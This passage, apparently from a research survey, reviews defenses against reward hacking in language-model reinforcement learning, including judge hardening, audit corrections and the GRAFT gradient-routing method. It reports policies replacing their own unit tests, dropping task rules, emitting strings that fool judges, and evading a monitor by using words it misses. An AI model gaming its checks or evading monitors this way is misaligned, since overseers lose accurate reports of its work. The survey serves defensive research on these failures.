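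The repair did not cover every trigger. A new search found strings that the hardened judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. The small policy in these runs apparently did not produce those strings, but a different policy might. Li, Wu and Liu tested the hardened judge with only one policy.

Zhao and colleagues trained a judge on truncated responses labeled as incorrect, to teach it that an opener such as "Thought process:" is not an answer. This reduced the judge's acceptance of such openers to 0.1%. They measured this on fixed responses and did not train a policy against the judge.

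Adding judges may help less than it seems, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges together provided about as much information as two independent ones. Methods that adjust for shared errors gave mixed results, and nobody has tested them in training.

Isomorphic checking kept the reward close to true performance in Helff and colleagues' training run, and it doesn't require a list of exploits. It also takes little compute, because it only runs the model's rule again on renamed trains.

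The method works only if a program can change something that a shortcut depends on but a correct answer does not. For the function that should return Fibonacci numbers, the program could change the inputs. A function that returns 55 for almost every input would fail when tested on n = 7, for which the answer is 13. There is no equally simple transformation for a medical explanation.

### Correcting for known error rates

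If a trainer knows how often the checker errs, a formula can correct the reward on average. Cai and colleagues studied two such methods, the backward and the forward correction. The backward correction follows from the formula for the expected reward under random errors. It subtracts the false positive rate from the observed reward and divides by J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates:

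corrected reward = (r − FPR)/J

Suppose the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of correct ones, so J = 1 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.6. An accepted response then gets a corrected reward of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.6 ≈ −0.17.

| True status | Chance of acceptance | Average corrected reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 70% | 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1 |
| Wrong | 10% | 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.17 = 0 |

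On average, the corrected rewards equal those of an exact checker. They are noisier, however, because the gap between the rewards for accepted and rejected responses grows from 1 to 1/J. At J = 0.1, the gap would be 10.

The forward correction needs only the false negative rate. For example, if the false negative rate is 0.3 and the false positive rate is 0.1, accepted responses can get a weight of 0.3, equal to the false negative rate, and rejected ones a weight of −0.7. Correct responses then average 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, and wrong ones average 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.6. A different false positive rate would change only the second average. Training would still discourage wrong responses as long as the two error rates summed to less than 1, which keeps J positive.

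A trainer can estimate the false negative rate during training by sending about 10% of the matcher's rejections to a small model. In an experiment with false negatives that depended on format, Gupta and Joshi report a score of 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. With real checkers, the corrections raised scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points over training with the matcher's reward. El Mansouri and colleagues gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics with reward models whose error rates they had estimated from labeled examples.

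These corrections have an effect only if trainers apply them after GRPO has normalized the rewards, because subtracting a constant from every reward and dividing by another leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. Random errors with the same rates everywhere change only the size of the plain policy gradient, so a large gain from correcting them must come from something else, such as error rates that differ between questions or an interaction with the normalization.

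The corrections fail when errors depend on the response, because they use only the verdict. Suppose the answer key to the prime-number question has 75 instead of the correct answer, 77. The backward correction above gives a reward of 1.5 to every response ending in 75 and −0.17 to every response ending in 77. Those values are based on 70% of correct responses passing, but here none do. An empty response that the judge accepts would also get 1.5. On keys made from a model's own mistakes, Zhu and Kang found that the forward correction failed even with the true error rates. Gupta and Joshi found that rechecking the keys was the only remedy for such errors. Neither correction has been tested against false positives that a policy can learn to trigger.

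### Correctness labels from outside

The checker's verdicts don't reveal which accepted responses are wrong, so some remedies add a more trusted source of verdicts. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty checker with an exact one at regular intervals. Gupta and Joshi report that with an exact check every tenth step, training that would otherwise have plateaued was only delayed. They needed an exact check every second step to prevent collapse, and the policy still produced the trigger.

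Average rewards may explain why collapse is harder to prevent. With an exact check every tenth step, a wrong response containing "python" still earns 0.9 on average. Qwen would earn less from arithmetic even after training with exact rewards, when it answered 85.6% of questions correctly. With an exact check every second step, the wrong response earns only 0.5, as it did in the runs that rewarded it half the time. The exact checks must also start early, because they provide no gradient once every rollout in a group is wrong.

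An exact check does not discourage a harmless trigger. A response that opens with "Certainly" and reaches the correct answer is rightly rewarded, so training does not push the policy to drop the word.

Moya and colleagues use the trusted labels more sparingly. Their method, projected audit correction, checks a random sample of the responses that the checker accepted and uses the results to change the direction of the update. Each round has five steps:

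1. The policy answers two questions eight times each, and the checker gives its verdicts as usual.
2. An auditor checks each accepted response with probability ρ and records whether it is correct.
3. The trainer estimates h, the direction that makes accepted errors more likely. Each error found counts 1/ρ times, to stand in for those that nobody audited.
4. The trainer estimates g, the direction that raises the acceptance rate, and removes from h the part that points along g.
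5. After the ordinary GRPO update, the trainer moves the parameters against what remains of h, usually by the same distance as the update itself.

The fourth step protects correct responses by removing the part of h, the gradient of the accepted-error rate, that lies along g, the gradient of the acceptance rate. Suppose the model has two parameters, with g = (3, 0) and h = (1, 1). The gradient of the correct-response rate is then g − h = (2, −1). Moving against h lowers accepted errors at a rate of 2, but it also lowers correct responses at a rate of 1. Removing the part of h along g leaves (0, 1). Moving against this vector lowers accepted errors at a rate of 1 and raises correct responses at the same rate, so the acceptance rate stays the same.

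They tested the method on the digit task in which copying a hint passes the check, with five seeds per setting:

| Training | Accepted responses audited | Correct | Accepted errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Without projection | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| With projection | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Without projection | A quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |
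| With projection | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses nearly matched full auditing and took an average of 72 labels per run, out of 320 responses. The projection sped up learning, with 85.0% correct after five rounds of full auditing, compared with 65.6% without the projection. It did not improve the final result, so the labels seem to matter more than the projection.

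The task suited sparse audits because the labels were exact and copying the hint works on every question, so correcting one audited error also helps suppress others. When wrong responses pass for many unrelated reasons, auditing one may help little with the rest. Very sparse audits are also noisy. At ρ = 0.01, a single discovered error would count 100 times. In a simulation where the auditor could check only a fixed set of responses, a small set left most of the accepted errors in place.

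### Limiting what the policy learns from a hack

Other methods don't need a correctness label for each rollout, but they do need a sign of which rollouts may be hacks. Detection alone doesn't stop the policy from learning a hack, so the trainer must also decide what to do with suspicious rollouts. The simplest option is to penalize them, but then the policy earns more reward from hacks the detector misses than from those it catches.

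Wu and Tang compared the model's activations on pairs of contrasting sentences to find a direction associated with shortcuts. They then reduced the advantage of rollouts that scored high on this direction, so that a successful hack had less influence on the update. Gupta and Joshi report that the hack rate of Phi-4-mini fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, while the share of programming problems it solved on the first attempt rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. When Wu and Tang suppressed the same direction only while the model was generating text, the hack rate was still 72.3%.

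The improvement is large, but a quarter of the responses still contained hacks. The method also requires access to the model's activations, and the test covered only one kind of exploit, in which the policy overwrites its grader.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, let the policy learn the hacks but store them in parameters that they later delete. Their method, GRAFT, keeps the original model fixed and adds two sets of neurons to each layer, called the retain adapter and the forget adapter. A monitor then determines which of them each rollout can change:

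- If the monitor does not flag the rollout, the update changes both adapters.
- If the monitor flags it as a hack, the update changes only the forget adapter, at double strength.

The forget adapter is removed after training. The monitor does not alter the rewards in the main environment, so a hack earns no extra reward if the monitor misses it.

They also exclude flagged rollouts from the group's average reward. Suppose a group contains a flagged hack and an honest success, each with reward 1, and two failures with reward 0. Only the three unflagged rollouts train the retain adapter. With the ordinary average of 0.5, their advantages are 1, −1 and −1, which add up to −1. Without the hack, the average is 1/3, and their advantages are 1.33, −0.67 and −0.67, which add up to zero.

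Both adapters are active during these rollouts, so the rollouts don't directly train the model in the form it will have after the deletion. Ward and colleagues therefore also train it with only the retain adapter switched on, in a second environment where hacking is impossible. In their largest reinforcement learning experiment, this second environment consisted of ordinary programming problems.

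That experiment trained Qwen3-8B on Countdown-Code, where the model returns both a solution and the function that tests it. The model can cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, removing the rule that each number may be used only once, or substituting an easier problem. The monitor detected every replaced test and none of the other hacks. Training started from a model that already hacked in 4.7% of its responses.

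Without any remedy, the policy replaced the test in most rollouts. Penalizing flagged rollouts eliminated replaced tests, but the policy then removed the rule about repeated numbers in about 26% of rollouts. A trainer who relied on the monitor would have seen no hacking. With GRAFT, up to 38% of rollouts contained replaced tests while both adapters were active. Removing the forget adapter reduced every kind of hacking to nearly zero. On a version of the task that allowed no hacking, the resulting model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the base model's.

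The undetected hacks probably failed to spread because replacing the test already earned the policy the full reward. The penalty, by contrast, removed the incentive to replace the test but didn't change the reward for the other hacks. Routing the updates was necessary. When Ward and colleagues trained both adapters on every rollout and then removed one, about 22% of responses still contained hacks. Training on the second environment alone caused no hacking but improved performance on the main task only slightly.

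Ward and colleagues also tested GRAFT in six simple environments with a model of 135 million parameters. In one, the model answers questions such as the color of a banana and earns a bonus for words such as "actually" and "indeed", but the monitor misses "indeed". When trained with a penalty for flagged hacks, the model learned to use "indeed" all the time. GRAFT avoided this kind of evasion in all six environments. But these runs had no separate second environment. When only the retain adapter was active, it was trained on the same task with a penalty for flagged hacks, so the monitor affected part of the reward.

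GRAFT still needs a monitor that catches some hacks. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes an attempt to do without labeled hacks. One adapter starts in a state that already favors hacking, so that it absorbs the updates related to hacking. This suppressed about 63% of the hacking, while earlier methods with labeled examples had nearly eliminated it.

Ward and colleagues also adapted GRAFT to imitation data. They trained Qwen3-32B on programming sessions that included hacks, and the resulting model never hacked, even when prompts encouraged it to. It solved as many tasks as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Filtering by true success, as Khalifa and colleagues did, needs a reliable verdict on every example, whereas GRAFT can work with a monitor that misses some hacks.

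### What researchers have tested in training

The table separates remedies that researchers have used while training a policy from those they have tried only on fixed responses or finished models.

| Remedy | Errors in the test | Tested in training? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole-number answers | False negatives from notation | Used, but without a comparison |
| Stronger unit tests | Faulty programs that pass | Yes, with little effect on accuracy |
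| Filtering imitation data | Inherited hacks | Yes |
| Second checker after a rejection | False negatives from notation | Yes |
| Judge retrained on discovered strings | Empty and other junk responses | Yes, with one policy |
| Judge retrained on truncated responses | Reasoning openers | No |
| Panels that adjust for shared errors | Mistakes that judges share | No |
| Hardened environments for agents | Exploits by finished models | No |
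| Isomorphic checking | Lists of names | Yes, in one run |
| Corrections for error rates | Random and format errors | Yes, but they failed on wrong answer keys |
| Exact check at intervals | Planted triggers | Yes |
| Projected audit correction | Copied hints | Yes, on one artificial task |
| Discounted advantages | An overwritten grader | Yes |
| GRAFT | Hacks that a monitor partly misses | Yes |

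Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested defenses against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on a single task or a few models. Projected audit correction and GRAFT, which their survey does not cover, add two more. No remedy has yet worked against random errors, persistent errors such as wrong answer keys, and exploitable errors at the same time.
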